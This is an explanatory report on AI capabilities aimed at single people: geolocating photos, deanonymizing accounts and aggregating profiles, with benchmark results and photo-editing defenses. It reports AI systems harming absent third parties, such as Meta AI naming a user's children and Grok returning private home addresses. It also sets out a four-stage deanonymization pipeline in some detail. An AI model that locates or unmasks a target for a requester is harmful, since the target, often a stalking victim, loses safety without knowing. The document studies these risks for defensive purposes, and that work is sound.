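# AI capabilities aimed at one person as a distinct category of risk

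## What counts as a capability aimed at one person

AI systems can work out where someone took a photograph, identify who runs an anonymous account, gather scattered facts into a profile, predict how a particular person will react to a message, and act against that person. Most uses of these capabilities are harmless, but they become a distinct concern when someone aims them at a particular person. The research literature has no settled name for capabilities used this way, so the working term here is "person-directed capability". The requester is the person who asks the AI system for something. The target is the person the request is about, who is usually absent from the conversation.

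In late summer 2026, Meta AI, the assistant built into Facebook, showed several of these skills in response to a few clicks. Kalie Robins, a mother in Utah, had posted a video of herself and one of her daughters singing in the car, and Meta AI suggested the question "Who's the child passenger?" under it. When Robins clicked, the answer named the girl and her sister, though Robins had published neither name on the account, and it seems to have drawn on years of posts by relatives, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information*. Another suggested question was where Robins lived. By her account in Tech Times UK's *Mum Claims Meta AI Surfaced Deleted Photo* (2026), the system combined older posts about places she had lived with newer ones about her current home, and the video itself carried no location. Meta conceded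 that the prompts "missed the mark" and said it had fixed the problem, according to Marketplace's *How a Meta AI prompt changed one mom's approach to online privacy* (2026).

### Three conditions

A capability is person-directed when it meets three conditions. First, the task singles out one person, by name, face, account or a description that fits nobody else. Second, the output is useful because it concerns that person; a stranger's address, for example, would be worthless to the requester. Third, any harm falls mainly on someone other than the requester. Instructions for making a toxin don't meet the second condition, since they are just as dangerous whoever is poisoned.

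This definition describes a use as much as a skill. No model has a separate ability for finding Kalie Robins, and the same computation that locates a stranger's selfie also sorts a family's holiday album. So nobody can tell from the model alone whether an answer belongs to the class, because that depends on who is asking about whom.

The definition also doesn't require the requester to be doing anything wrong. A reporter who unmasks a corrupt official meets every condition. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build profiles of individuals, lists motives ranging from phishing and harassment to improving an online shop's product recommendations. In the paper, the victim is the person whose scattered traces someone else collects, often without consent. The paper describes the wrong as a breach of contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy as information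 flowing according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it.

Robins asked the questions, so she was both requester and target for facts about herself. Her daughters were targets in the full sense, because someone else was asking about them. A stranger might have got different answers from the same prompts, because Meta's spokesperson said the answers used only information the person asking could already see.

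### Four cases at the edge

Mass surveillance is the hardest case to classify. Suppose a government runs a model over a city's messages and gets back the names of four hundred people who plan to join a protest. This sweep falls outside the category because nobody singled those people out beforehand, and the operator would have accepted anyone who fitted the criterion. If an official then takes one name off the list and asks where she lives, that search falls inside the category. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing AI agents to the people who run them, makes a similar distinction when it sorts abuse by target. It counts impersonation, scams, blackmail and harassment as attacks on individuals, and disinformation and market manipulation as attacks on collectives. The distinction is less clear when searches take little effort. If the official can look up all four hundred addresses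 as easily as one, the sweep has become four hundred searches aimed at individuals, and it makes sense to count it that way.

Language models also sometimes repeat personal details memorized from their training text, such as a phone number at the foot of an old email. When the number appears in an answer about something else, it is a leak that may harm its owner, but nobody was looking for that person and the number means nothing to the reader. When a requester asks for a named woman's number and the model supplies it from memory, all the conditions hold, and it makes no difference to her whether the number came from the model's weights or from a web search.

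A chatbot that feeds its own user's delusions falls outside this category because the requester is the one harmed, although the chatbot may know the user very well and the results can be terrible. Excluding this case also makes practical sense, because a user can read the answers and stop, while a target generally doesn't know that a conversation took place. Warnings, break reminders and complaint buttons work for users but do nothing for a target. If an ex-partner sets up the chatbot to feed the user's delusions, the case does count, because the ex-partner is the real requester.

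Making a sexualized fake image of a real person belongs in this category even though, unlike revealing an address or a name, it discloses no fact about anyone. The maker chooses a specific person, an image of an invented person would not serve the same purpose, and the person depicted bears the harm.

### Finding people before AI

Long before chatbots, anyone willing to make the effort could find a person's home address. Addresses appear in property, court and voter records, many of which are open to the public in the United States. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, describes how people used to get them. The searcher had to know roughly where the person lived, go to the government building, complete whatever steps the office required, and perhaps wait.

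Data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, removed most of that work. The US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (2014), studied nine of them and found that they typically operate without consumers' knowledge. Much of the trade serves marketing and fraud prevention, and the FTC acknowledged that consumers get some benefit from it. People-search sites are the most important of the brokers' products for finding someone. They draw on sources ranging from social media accounts to official records, according to a law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *FTC Data Broker Report Calls for More Transparency and Consumer Control*. According to Sherman, the broker digitizes public records, links each one to a specific person, and puts the result online, where a search may cost a few dollars or less and the seller seldom checks buyers carefully. The buyer needs a name, and perhaps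 a rough age to distinguish people who share it, and can be anywhere in the country.

A chatbot can pass on information from this trade. Sherman describes a December 2025 test in which the magazine Futurism gave Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok returned a correct, current home address for at least 10 of them and a current work address for four more. The test was small and covered only one chatbot, but Grok cited a data broker as the source for at least some of the home addresses. In those cases, the broker had already found the address, and Grok made it easier to get.

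When no broker sold a fact, someone had to search for it. Open-source investigators search publicly available material, which takes skill and hours of work. Journalists and crowds do this too. *Doxing* (Douglas, 2016) describes the "Human Flesh Search Engine", Chinese internet users who jointly hunt for evidence of wrongdoing, often by officials. Even a careful search may not find the right answer. Newsweek named a man as the creator of Bitcoin, but he has consistently denied it, and the creator's identity was still uncertain when Douglas wrote.

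Douglas thought the internet had already made dossier-building possible for almost anyone with "the desire and the time". Those were the remaining barriers. People search for someone when the result is worth more to them than the time and money it takes, and no stranger wanted most people's addresses that badly. This protected most people, but it did little for a woman whose former partner was willing to spend a week searching. Sherman notes that abusers have used brokers for decades to hunt people down, and that women have borne most of the harm.

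### Practical obscurity

In American law, "practical obscurity" is the protection that comes from facts being public but hard to find and combine. The glossary of the Society of American Archivists traces the term to the U.S. Supreme Court's *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), where the Court credits the phrase to the government's side.

A CBS correspondent and a press-freedom group asked the FBI for one man's rap sheet, a summary of a person's arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms. The FBI kept rap sheets on more than 24 million people. The requesters relied on the Freedom of Information Act, which opens federal records to anyone but exempts law-enforcement records whose release could reasonably be expected to be an unwarranted invasion of privacy. They wanted only matters of public record, and argued that the man had almost no interest in hiding a compilation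 of events that were already public. A court of appeals called that interest minimal at best, but the Supreme Court reversed its decision.

The Court's reasoning depended on how much work it takes to gather the records. Justice Stevens wrote for the Court that if the items on a rap sheet were freely available, nobody would need the Act to get them, and the government would not have spent federal money compiling them. The Court saw "a vast difference" between records that might be found by a diligent search of courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerized summary held in one place. It said a compilation's power to affect privacy "outstrips the combined power of the bits of information contained within". The Court found the interest in practical obscurity strongest when the subject is a private citizen and the government merely holds the compilation, and it exempted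 rap sheets from disclosure as a category, without case-by-case weighing.

Meta's defense of its prompts comes close to the argument that lost in 1989. According to Tech Times UK, the spokesperson said that answers rest on information the user can already reach. Even if that is true of every post involved, a viewer who wanted the girls' names would previously have had to read through years of their grandparents' posts, and with the suggested question they had to click once. The 1989 ruling gives Robins no claim against Meta, though. The Court was interpreting one exemption in a statute about federal agencies' records, and it said in a footnote that whether someone could sue for invasion of privacy was a separate question.

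### What a target loses

Obscurity is one of several things a person can lose this way. The most useful list of them comes from work on doxxing, which means publishing someone's personal information without consent, often to intimidate or punish them. *Doxing*, a literature review from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), treats Douglas's paper as the most prominent theoretical basis for classifying types of doxxing. Douglas builds on Gary Marx's list of seven kinds of "identity knowledge", which include legal name, physical location, pseudonyms and regular habits. Doxxing someone means publicly releasing one of these kinds of knowledge in a way that verifiably ties it to another.

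Douglas distinguishes three types by what they take from the target:

- Deanonymizing doxxing reveals who someone is, typically the person behind a pseudonym. The target loses anonymity.
- Targeting doxxing reveals where someone can be physically found, such as a home address. The target loses obscurity. A phone number doesn't qualify, because it leads to a name and not to a place.
- Delegitimizing doxxing releases private material meant to damage someone's reputation or character. The target loses credibility.

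One type often leads to another. A legal name makes an address easier to find, and Douglas observes that delegitimizing a person gives harassers a supposed motive to use the means that targeting provides. He thinks exposing real wrongdoing can justify naming or discrediting a person, but only as far as the exposure requires. He doesn't think it can justify targeting, because targeting deliberately raises the risk of physical harm.

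The material does not have to be secret. In 1997 a website called the Nuremberg Files began listing American doctors who performed abortions, with personal details about them and their families. Some of this information, such as clinic addresses, was probably already public. Douglas classifies the site as targeting doxxing partly because it presented the information in a way that promoted harassment. ICCT concludes from this work that systematically bundling scattered facts can itself be doxxing.

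Fake images fit Douglas's scheme badly. He separates doxxing from gossip on the grounds that a doxxer releases documentary evidence of something, actual or "believed to be actual". Real intimate photographs posted without consent are one of his examples of delegitimizing. A fake might qualify as "believed to be actual" if it passes for real, but it does not if everybody knows it is fake, though the humiliation may be much the same.

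Anderson and Wood (2021), in *Doxxing*, reviewed 32 papers and added a fourth type to the typology, in which an organization loses competitive advantage. This type falls outside a class concerned with single people. They also crossed the types with seven motives: extortion, silencing, retribution, control, reputation-building, public interest, and no intention, though Douglas would not call an accidental release doxxing.

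Researchers in Hong Kong used the term "social doxing" for students who dug up information about someone they liked and released none of it. Anderson and Wood reject this use because, without a release, there is no doxxing, only surveillance of one person by another. They are right about the word, but requiring a release leaves a large gap when the concept is applied to AI. A stalker who gets an address from a chatbot and tells nobody has not doxxed the target, but the target has still lost their obscurity to the person they most needed it against.

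The same Hong Kong research included a survey of 2,120 secondary school students. Anderson and Wood report that 50.7% of respondents said a classmate had doxxed them and 4.1% said a stranger had. Schoolchildren in one city are a narrow sample, but the pattern fits the idea that the effort of finding personal details held strangers back, because a classmate often already knows the victim's phone number.

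### The five abilities

Two kinds of AI system make it easier to gather information about one person. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so a user can give it a photo and ask which street it shows. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as web search, using the result of each step to choose the next. 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* describes a system that two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, built in 2024. It connected camera glasses to facial recognition and other services, and went automatically from a stranger's face to a name, a phone number and a home address. The students meant it as a warning and did not release the code. They had to connect the steps themselves, but an agent can attempt a similar chain of searches for someone who cannot program.

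Five abilities make up the class. Locating means working out where a person is or was. Its best-studied form is geolocation, which uses what a photo shows, without stored GPS data, to infer where someone took it. Identifying means putting a name to a face, or linking an anonymous account or record to a real identity (deanonymization). Aggregating means combining separate pieces of information about a person to reveal more than the pieces do separately. Modeling means predicting how the target will respond and what would persuade them. Acting means anything the system then does to the target or helps the requester do, such as publishing the target's address, impersonating them, or faking their image.

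## Working out where a photo was taken

Phones can store GPS coordinates in a photo's EXIF metadata. Deleting that data before posting removes the coordinates, but a vision-language model can still use the scene in the photo to infer where it was taken. In *GEO-Detective*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) altered or forged the metadata of test photos and asked OpenAI's o3 model where each one came from. It named the right city for 27% of them, the same share as before the change.

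### From clues to coordinates

A vision-language model learns from its training data what places look like, including their road markings, roofs, plants and scripts. When a user gives it a photo, it matches clues in the image against that knowledge and narrows the location from country to city to street. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao et al., 2026) examined the reasoning that Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote out while locating photos. For photos it placed within a kilometer, the model relied on small local details. Signs came up in 69% of these cases, small pieces of street infrastructure in 66%, building architecture in 56% and road features in 55%. For photos it placed only roughly, it relied on vegetation and climate (75% each), which can suggest a region but rarely identify a street.

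Common clues can identify a place when they appear together. In one of the team's examples, the photo shows an outdoor shopping street with the signs of three chain stores, red curbs and modern black streetlights. Plenty of American towns have each of these, but far fewer have all three chains in one development. The model named the right development, in Austin, Texas. It also named an apartment building as the place where the photographer had been standing.

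A model's written reasoning may not accurately describe what produced its answer. In *GeoCloak*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this on a photo that a model had placed in Columbus, Ohio. The model had cited a luxury storefront as its main evidence, but when the researchers erased the storefront, it still answered Columbus and cited other details. Cropping out a street sign is therefore a weak precaution, since the rest of the photo may still reveal the location.

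### Scoring a guess

Researchers usually measure the straight-line distance over the Earth's surface between the guessed coordinates and the true ones, then report the share of photos within a set distance: 1 km for "street level", 25 km for a city, and 200 km for a region. "Street level" is less precise than it sounds, because a circle with a 1 km radius covers about three square kilometers and in a dense city can hold thousands of homes.

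Average error can be misleading. Gemini 3 Flash had a median error of 9 km on Shi and colleagues' photos but a mean error of 521 km, because a few guesses landed on the wrong continent. Another common score comes from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess the location of Google Street View images. It gives 5000 × exp(−d / 1492.7) points for an error of d kilometers. A guess 500 meters off earns about 4,998 points and one 5 km off earns about 4,983, so the score barely distinguishes finding someone's block from finding only their side of town.

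### What the 2025 tests found

Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, built their test around the photos that could do the most harm. They sorted photos by whether one identifiable person is the main subject, and by whether the photo shows a home or the private space beside it, such as a fenced yard. Level 1 photos feature a person but no home, and the risk ends when the person leaves. In Level 2 photos, only the home criterion is met, and the risk lasts. Level 3 photos meet both criteria.

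The researchers took 500 photos themselves with iPhones, in six areas of California, and staged more than 100 of the scenes. A separate group of photos relies on reflections in glass and car bodies, after a case in which a stalker used the reflection in a Japanese singer's eyes to locate her. The team ran 13 models on the photos and recruited 268 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The recruits could search the web but had less than six months' experience of geolocation.

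The people's median error was 37 km, compared with 4.4 km for GPT-5 and 4.6 km for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These medians make the models look more accurate than they were, because each covers only the photos for which that model gave a usable address. GPT-4o's median was 0.4 km, but it answered for just 13% of the photos, presumably the easy ones, while the people answered for 99%.

Luo and colleagues also reported a fairer comparison: the share of all photos, answered or not, placed within 1,850 feet (564 meters) of the true location. California's privacy law uses that radius to define precise geolocation. The people scored 6.0%, GPT-5 17.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.7%. Every version of Claude tested scored below the people, largely because it seldom gave an address. An untrained person using one of the best models would therefore be about three times as likely to get close, but would still miss about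 four times out of five.

The team's summary score, GLARE, estimates how many bits of information a model's answers reveal about the photographer's position. Each bit halves the area left to search. The formula divides the Earth's land area by the product of π, the median error and the mean error, takes the base-2 logarithm, weights it by the share of photos answered, and adds a small term for the act of answering. The published scores are multiplied by 100. Without that scaling, people score 13.1 bits and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 17.0, which corresponds to a search area roughly one-fifteenth the size. But recognizing only that the photo shows California already provides more than eight of those bits.

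A much higher figure comes from PRIV-LOC, a project with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on four sets of photos. GPT-4.1 located 61% of the photos in a set resembling social media posts to within 1 km, and 19% of 3,000 Flickr photos to the same accuracy. It located only 11.6% of street-view images from around the world, even to within 100 km.

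Grainge and colleagues suspect that the models' training data explains the gap, and they conclude that the models are better at "people-centric environments" than at places in general. Differences between the test photos may explain much of the gap more simply. About 85% of the social-media-style photos contain readable text, while the street-view test used 500 images drawn at random from a worldwide collection, which include rural areas and show fewer recognizable landmarks. Luo and colleagues' results also count against the idea that photos of people's daily lives are inherently easy to locate. The same GPT-4.1 placed only 14% of their photos within 564 meters, and its median error was 6 km even among the photos it answered. The 61% reflects accuracy on photos with a legible shop name, which many real posts include.

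### What tools add

An agent can use tools to work out where a photo was taken, as well as examine the image itself. Zhang and colleagues' agent, GEO-Detective, first rates how hard a photo is to place. It then chooses among several tools, including cropping the photo to its informative parts and running a reverse image search. If the result is too vague, it tries another tool.

The gains were modest and came mostly on hard photos. Among photos the system rated "difficult", the agent raised o3's accuracy from 35.5% to 40.1% for the country and from 9.7% to 11.7% for the city. On moderately hard photos it did slightly worse than o3 alone, since similar-looking pictures from elsewhere can mislead it. The share of "unknown" answers on difficult photos changed more, falling from 46% to 23%, but the share of correct cities rose by only two percentage points. Most of the additional answers therefore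 seem to have named the wrong city. Wrong answers create a separate risk, because a requester who trusts a wrong address may go to a stranger's home.

Shi and colleagues measured the effect of web search separately, using the small model GPT-5-mini. Search raised the share of photos placed within 1 km from 7.6% to 11.1% but left the share within 25 km almost unchanged, at 38% compared with 39% without it. Search seems to help a model that has already identified the right city find the right block. When the researchers made the model list its clues first and then narrow the location level by level, searching at each level, it placed 17% of photos within 1 km. This procedure cost less than 20 cents a photo.

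### Models of late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic said its models were approaching "superhuman capabilities" for locating outdoor photos. Anthropic's *YFCC100M Photo Geolocation*, the chart behind the claim, covers 6,000 photos and compares the models' median error with that of GeoGuessr players. The players' figures come from a 2024 study, and people playing a game have different habits and goals from professional investigators.

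*Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026), from the open-source investigative group Bellingcat, tested each model on 52 photos that had never been published online, so they could not have been in any model's training data. Postma and Ramalho chose harder photos than in their 2025 rounds and accepted only one set of coordinates per photo. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed more than half of the photos within 25 km of the correct location, and several models placed at least 10 of the 52 within 1 km. Postma and Ramalho call this a marked improvement, but no model came close to reliably finding the exact spot.

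| Test | Photos | Best result close to the true spot |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 500 taken by the researchers in California | 19.7% within 564 m (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Grainge and colleagues | Social-media-style photos | 61% within 1 km (GPT-4.1) |
| Grainge and colleagues | 3,000 from Flickr | 19.1% within 1 km (GPT-4.1) |
| Shi and colleagues | 525 outdoor photos without famous landmarks | 25.7% within 1 km (Gemini 3 Flash) |
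| Postma and Ramalho | 52 unpublished and deliberately hard | At least 19% within 1 km (several models) |

These rows don't establish a trend, because the photos differ more than the models do. Public benchmarks may also overstate how well models can locate photos. More than half of Shi and colleagues' photos come from older public collections, which the models may have seen in training.

Other 2026 tests also show that models are better at identifying the city than the street. In *GeoAgent* (2026), models moved through street scenes before guessing. Gemini 3 Flash had a median error of 5 km, compared with 996 km for the human reference, and named the right city half the time. In *ERGeoBench* (2026), which tests whether models can name the correct street, the same model scored highest of nine but was right less than 9% of the time. Neither test included the models that did best in Bellingcat's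 testing.

### Locating a scene and locating a person

All these tests measure how well a model can work out where a photo was taken. To locate a person, a requester also has to know who was there and when. Either task can be done without the other.

Suppose a woman posts a picture of herself in front of the Eiffel Tower from an account that gives her name. Any current model can identify the location, and so can almost any stranger. The picture doesn't reliably show when it was taken. If she posts it a week after the trip, someone who asks a model for the location learns only that she once visited a place that several million other tourists have visited. If she posts it while she is still there, the location is useful for perhaps an hour, although it also reveals that she isn't at home.

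Now suppose she posts a selfie from her front porch. The model's guess may be several kilometers off, which counts as a failure at street level. When the photo was taken hardly matters, because she will be back tonight and most nights after that. Her account again supplies her name, and a name plus a rough area is often enough to find the right person in the property records and broker listings that already hold home addresses. Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful once it finds the correct city, because that greatly narrows the search. For a requester who has a name, accuracy within 25 km may matter more than accuracy within 1 km.

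Luo and colleagues' results follow the same division. Average accuracy was 11 percentage points lower on Level 2 photos, which show a home, than on Level 1 photos, which show a person out in the world, and another three points lower on Level 3 photos. So the general-purpose models of 2025 were worst at locating the photos whose locations stay useful longest.

That may be less reassuring than it seems, because some developers are working specifically on homes. TechSpot's *Police are using AI to locate homes from a single interior photo* (2026) describes Raven, a tool used by the Los Angeles Police Department and the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office that can locate a home from a picture of a washing machine. *This AI tool can now turn ordinary household photos into location clues* (Cawley, 2026) mentions the height of a household's towels as another possible clue. Judged by the tests above, a photo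 with no street, sign or sky in it would have seemed safe.

When a photo comes without a name, however, the requester may learn from the model exactly which street corner it shows but nothing about who the passer-by is.

### The same skill in an investigator's hands

Journalists and human-rights investigators locate photos to check whether an event happened where someone says it did. The work is slow, and the models speed it up. Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, likened the change in tools between 2023 and spring 2025 to swapping a hand whisk for an electric one, but said that users still have to check the results (quoted in Willison, 2025).

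The checking is still necessary because the models fail unpredictably, and a newer one can be worse. In Bellingcat's August 2025 round, OpenAI's o4-mini-high correctly identified a city street, while the newer GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode pointed to the wrong country, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). Postma and Ramalho stress that a wrong location can get people killed when armed forces rely on it. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) treats the ability as partly military and warns that it makes models useful to people who want to misuse them for surveillance.

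A model that locates photos too unreliably for journalism can still be accurate enough for a stalker. If it is right a quarter of the time, an investigator can use its answers only as leads, because publishing a wrong location could damage their reputation. A stalker can try several wrong streets before finding the right one, since checking each takes an afternoon and the mistakes stay private.

The purpose of the work also differs, because an investigator usually wants to locate a scene, such as the crossroads where a shell landed or the building behind a line of prisoners. Banning all geolocation to stop requests about photos of people's porches and bedrooms would also block this work. Telling the two apart requires judgment about context, and models are not yet good at it. *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested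 14 models and found that they often gave away too much in sensitive settings.

### Editing the photo before posting it

If models can't be relied on to refuse, people can try altering their photos before posting them. Luo and colleagues tested five defenses, including blurring revealing details and adding visual noise, and found none that protected photos reliably without spoiling them or blocking harmless uses. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a visible watermark prohibiting geolocation, which raised the share of "unknown" answers from o3 from 33% to 94%. But the watermark disfigures the photo and works only as long as models comply with it.

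Two defenses from autumn 2026 instead plant false clues about where a photo was taken. GeoShift, proposed by Shi and colleagues, starts from the photo's true location and looks for a distant place with similar climate, terrain and building density. It then changes a few small details to match that place, about three per photo in its stronger version. In one example, it renamed a ship, changed "Berkeley" to "Sydney" on a sign, and replaced the American flag with the Australian one. The model that had placed the original photo in San Diego placed the edited version in Sydney.

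Across the 525 photos, GeoShift raised Gemini 3 Flash's median error from 9 km to 1,156 km and cut the share of photos it placed within 1 km of the true location from 25.7% to 3.8%. That version sends the photo to a commercial model to plan the edits, which is awkward for someone trying to keep the photo private. When a smaller model on the researchers' own hardware planned the edits, the median error rose to only 229 km, and Gemini still placed 9.3% of photos within 1 km. An outside service still made the edits in that version.

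GeoCloak, from Xu and colleagues, changes a single location clue in a photo. It makes three versions, one with the clue removed, one with it replaced and one with a misleading clue added. It then keeps the version that moves a test model's guess furthest. On 172 of Luo and colleagues' photos, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 44.6% to 11.8% for the city and from 12.1% to 3.0% for the street. The system did not use Gemini to make the edits, so the protection carries over between models to some extent.

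GeoCloak also found that adding a false clue to a photo works better than hiding a real one. With o3 as the attacker, masking the chosen clue lowered city-level accuracy only from 28.6% to 25.4%, and always removing it lowered accuracy to 22.1%. Accuracy fell to 13.2% when a false clue was always added, and to 9.4% with the full procedure. When one clue is hidden, the model can still use the others, but a false clue can lead it to discount them.

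Both defenses have weaknesses. About a third of the photos that Gemini 3 Flash still located after GeoShift's edits contained a landmark-like feature that no small edit could disguise. In the other two-thirds, the model detected that the clues contradicted one another and rejected the planted ones. An attacker who asks for three guesses gets at least one within 25 km for 24% of the protected photos, compared with 12% for a single guess. If the software makes one photo look like Sydney and another from the same place look like Lisbon, the mismatch reveals the editing.

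The tests leave out some of the most sensitive pictures. GeoShift's benchmark contains only outdoor photos, and Xu and colleagues used only the Level 1 and reflections photos from the California set, not the home photos of Levels 2 and 3. Most of the models used to test GeoCloak date from 2025, and its designers acknowledge that they have not yet tested it against an attacker who adapts to it.

Planted evidence can also mislead people who mean no harm. Fact-checkers try to catch street scenes that have been altered to suggest the wrong country, and neither system marks its edits so that honest viewers can identify them. Viewers may not notice the edits on their own. In a study with 20 participants, people judged 85% of GeoCloak's pictures natural, compared with 98% of the originals. These tools also protect only photos that someone runs through them before posting, so they would do nothing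 for Kalie Robins's daughters, whose relatives had been posting about them for years.

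## Putting a name to an anonymous account or a face

Computer scientists treat identifying someone as a matching problem. The searcher has one record without a name, such as a face or the posts of a pseudonymous account, and tries to find the same person in a pool of people whose names are known. This gets harder as the pool grows, because more people in it will resemble the target by chance. The right person may also not be in the pool, in which case the correct answer is to name nobody.

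### How few facts it takes

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that zip code, birth date and sex together single out 87% of the US population. About 30,000 zip codes, 29,000 birth dates (eighty years' worth) and two sexes give more than 1.7 billion combinations. There are several times more combinations than Americans, so most people have one that nobody else shares.

In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov did something similar with movie ratings that Netflix had released without its customers' names. They matched the ratings to public profiles on the film website IMDb, and a handful of films could be enough to link the two. Their method scores each pair of profiles by the films they share, giving obscure films more weight, and names the best-scoring candidate only if the score is high enough. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization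 with LLMs*, rebuilt this attack to compare it with their own. In their version a film that c people have rated has weight 1/log(1 + c), so a film with ten ratings counts nearly four times as much as one with ten thousand.

The Netflix attack needed structured data, meaning facts already laid out in a table. Forum posts, by contrast, may mention a commute, a former employer and a sick dog, in no order and over several years. Until recently, a person had to read them to find the clues. Skilled investigators did this for important targets, and practical obscurity protected everyone else.

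### An agent that names accounts

Lermen and colleagues had language models do the reading. Their first experiment targeted 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. A model summarized each user's posts into a description of their career, interests and other details. The researchers removed names, handles and links that would lead straight to the person, then gave the description to an agent with web search and asked it to identify the user.

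The agent named the right person for 226 users, the wrong person for 25, and nobody for 86. (The paper's counts add up to 337, one short of the 338 users.) Precision, the share of the agent's answers that were right, was 90%. Recall, the share of all users it identified correctly, was 67%.

Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name when failures are included. Lermen and colleagues say the agent did in minutes what could take a dedicated investigator hours, though they didn't time any investigators.

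| Group | Targets | Right | Wrong | No name given | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 72% |
| Reddit users discussing careers | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 | 90% |
| Interviewed scientists | 33 | 9 | 2 | 22 | 82% |

The agent did worst with the people discussing their careers. After the researchers removed the direct identifiers, the remaining text from many of these users described software work in general terms, without naming an employer or a project.

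The scientists are the most realistic group because their anonymity was real. Anthropic had interviewed 125 scientists about how they use AI and published the transcripts with some details removed. Another researcher, Tianshi Li, had already identified six scientists from 24 of the interviews. Lermen and colleagues tested their agent on 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent produced 11 names, and the researchers judged nine of them correct.

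They had no answer key, so they judged the results by hand, and they acknowledge that they can't fully verify them. The 22 blanks include both cases where the agent found nobody and cases where the model refused, so a more compliant model might have named more people. On the other hand, scientists are unusually easy to identify, because the project they describe to an interviewer is often one they have published under their own name.

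### Four stages

It is hard to tell how much of the agent's success came from the model and how much from the search engine it used. So the team also built a system of separate stages without web search and tested it on a fixed pool of accounts.

This test ran in the opposite direction, starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looking for each person's account among about 89,000 active Hacker News users. A stalker or a suspicious employer would work this way, since they already have the name and want to know what that person writes anonymously.

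In the first stage, extract, a language model reads a user's posts and briefly summarizes whatever might identify them. The second stage, search, converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, so the system can quickly find the candidates closest to the target. In the third stage, reason, a model compares these candidates with the target and chooses one or none. The last stage, calibrate, gives each match a confidence score, and the system names someone only when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces mistakes but also reduces how many people the system names.

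| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix-style matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

With the threshold set so that 99% of answers were right, the older method found one of the 987 people (0.1%), and the full system found 45.1%. Most of the gain at that level came from the reason stage. Two engineers with the same city and specialty have similar embeddings, but a model that reads both summaries can detect, for example, that one graduated ten years too late.

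The jump from 0.1% to 45.1% makes the old method look worse than it is, because Narayanan and Shmatikov designed it for ratings and here it had to work with lists of job titles, schools and programming languages. A fairer comparison used film discussions on Reddit. The team split each user's posts between the site's main film forum and several smaller ones, and gave both methods the same list of films and estimated ratings. At 99% precision, recall rose from zero with the old method to only 2.8% with the new one.

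In this test, the system matched a much larger share of the users who had written more. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. The system relies mainly on what people write about, so someone who disguises their prose style but keeps mentioning their city and trade gains little protection.

A third test split Reddit users' histories into earlier and later halves, with a one-year gap between them, and the system matched the halves for about a third of users at 99% precision. That figure matters less for a single target because it depends on ranking thousands of proposed matches against one another, which Lermen and colleagues say is infeasible for an attacker pursuing one person.

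The models may succeed partly from memory, because they have probably seen Hacker News and Reddit in training, and a person identified that way still loses their anonymity. Memory can't be the whole explanation, since letting the model reason for longer raised recall in the LinkedIn test from 36.0% to 45.1% at 99% precision.

Real candidate pools can also be far larger than 89,000. Recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000, and extrapolating that trend gives about 45% with a million. But the tested models date from late 2025, so the results probably understate what late-2026 models can do when they don't refuse.

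### Where the answer key came from

Researchers have to know who owns each account to score a system like this. Identifying anonymous owners would do the harm they are trying to warn about.

Lermen and colleagues got around this in two ways. The Hacker News users had never been anonymous, because their public bios linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then tested whether the system could restore the connection. For Reddit, they split each user's account in two, so they knew which halves matched without needing names. They ran no tests on truly pseudonymous Hacker News or Reddit accounts. They did test the system on the interviewed scientists, but pointed out that Li had already published a similar attack. The team did not release its code or data.

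Both solutions make the task easier than usual. Someone who links to their LinkedIn page has no reason to hide where they work, and the researchers left universities, cities and named colleagues in the descriptions. A woman hiding from a former husband presumably writes more carefully. The two halves of a single account are also more alike than a person's official and secret accounts. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge all this and accept that their recall figures may be too high.

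They argue that the error rate carries over, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to make more wrong guesses about ordinary accounts than about the ones in the test. Even if that is right, the precision doesn't carry over, because it also depends on how many of the accounts can be identified.

### When most accounts can't be identified

The following example is an illustration. It applies the agent's measured rates to an invented set of accounts.

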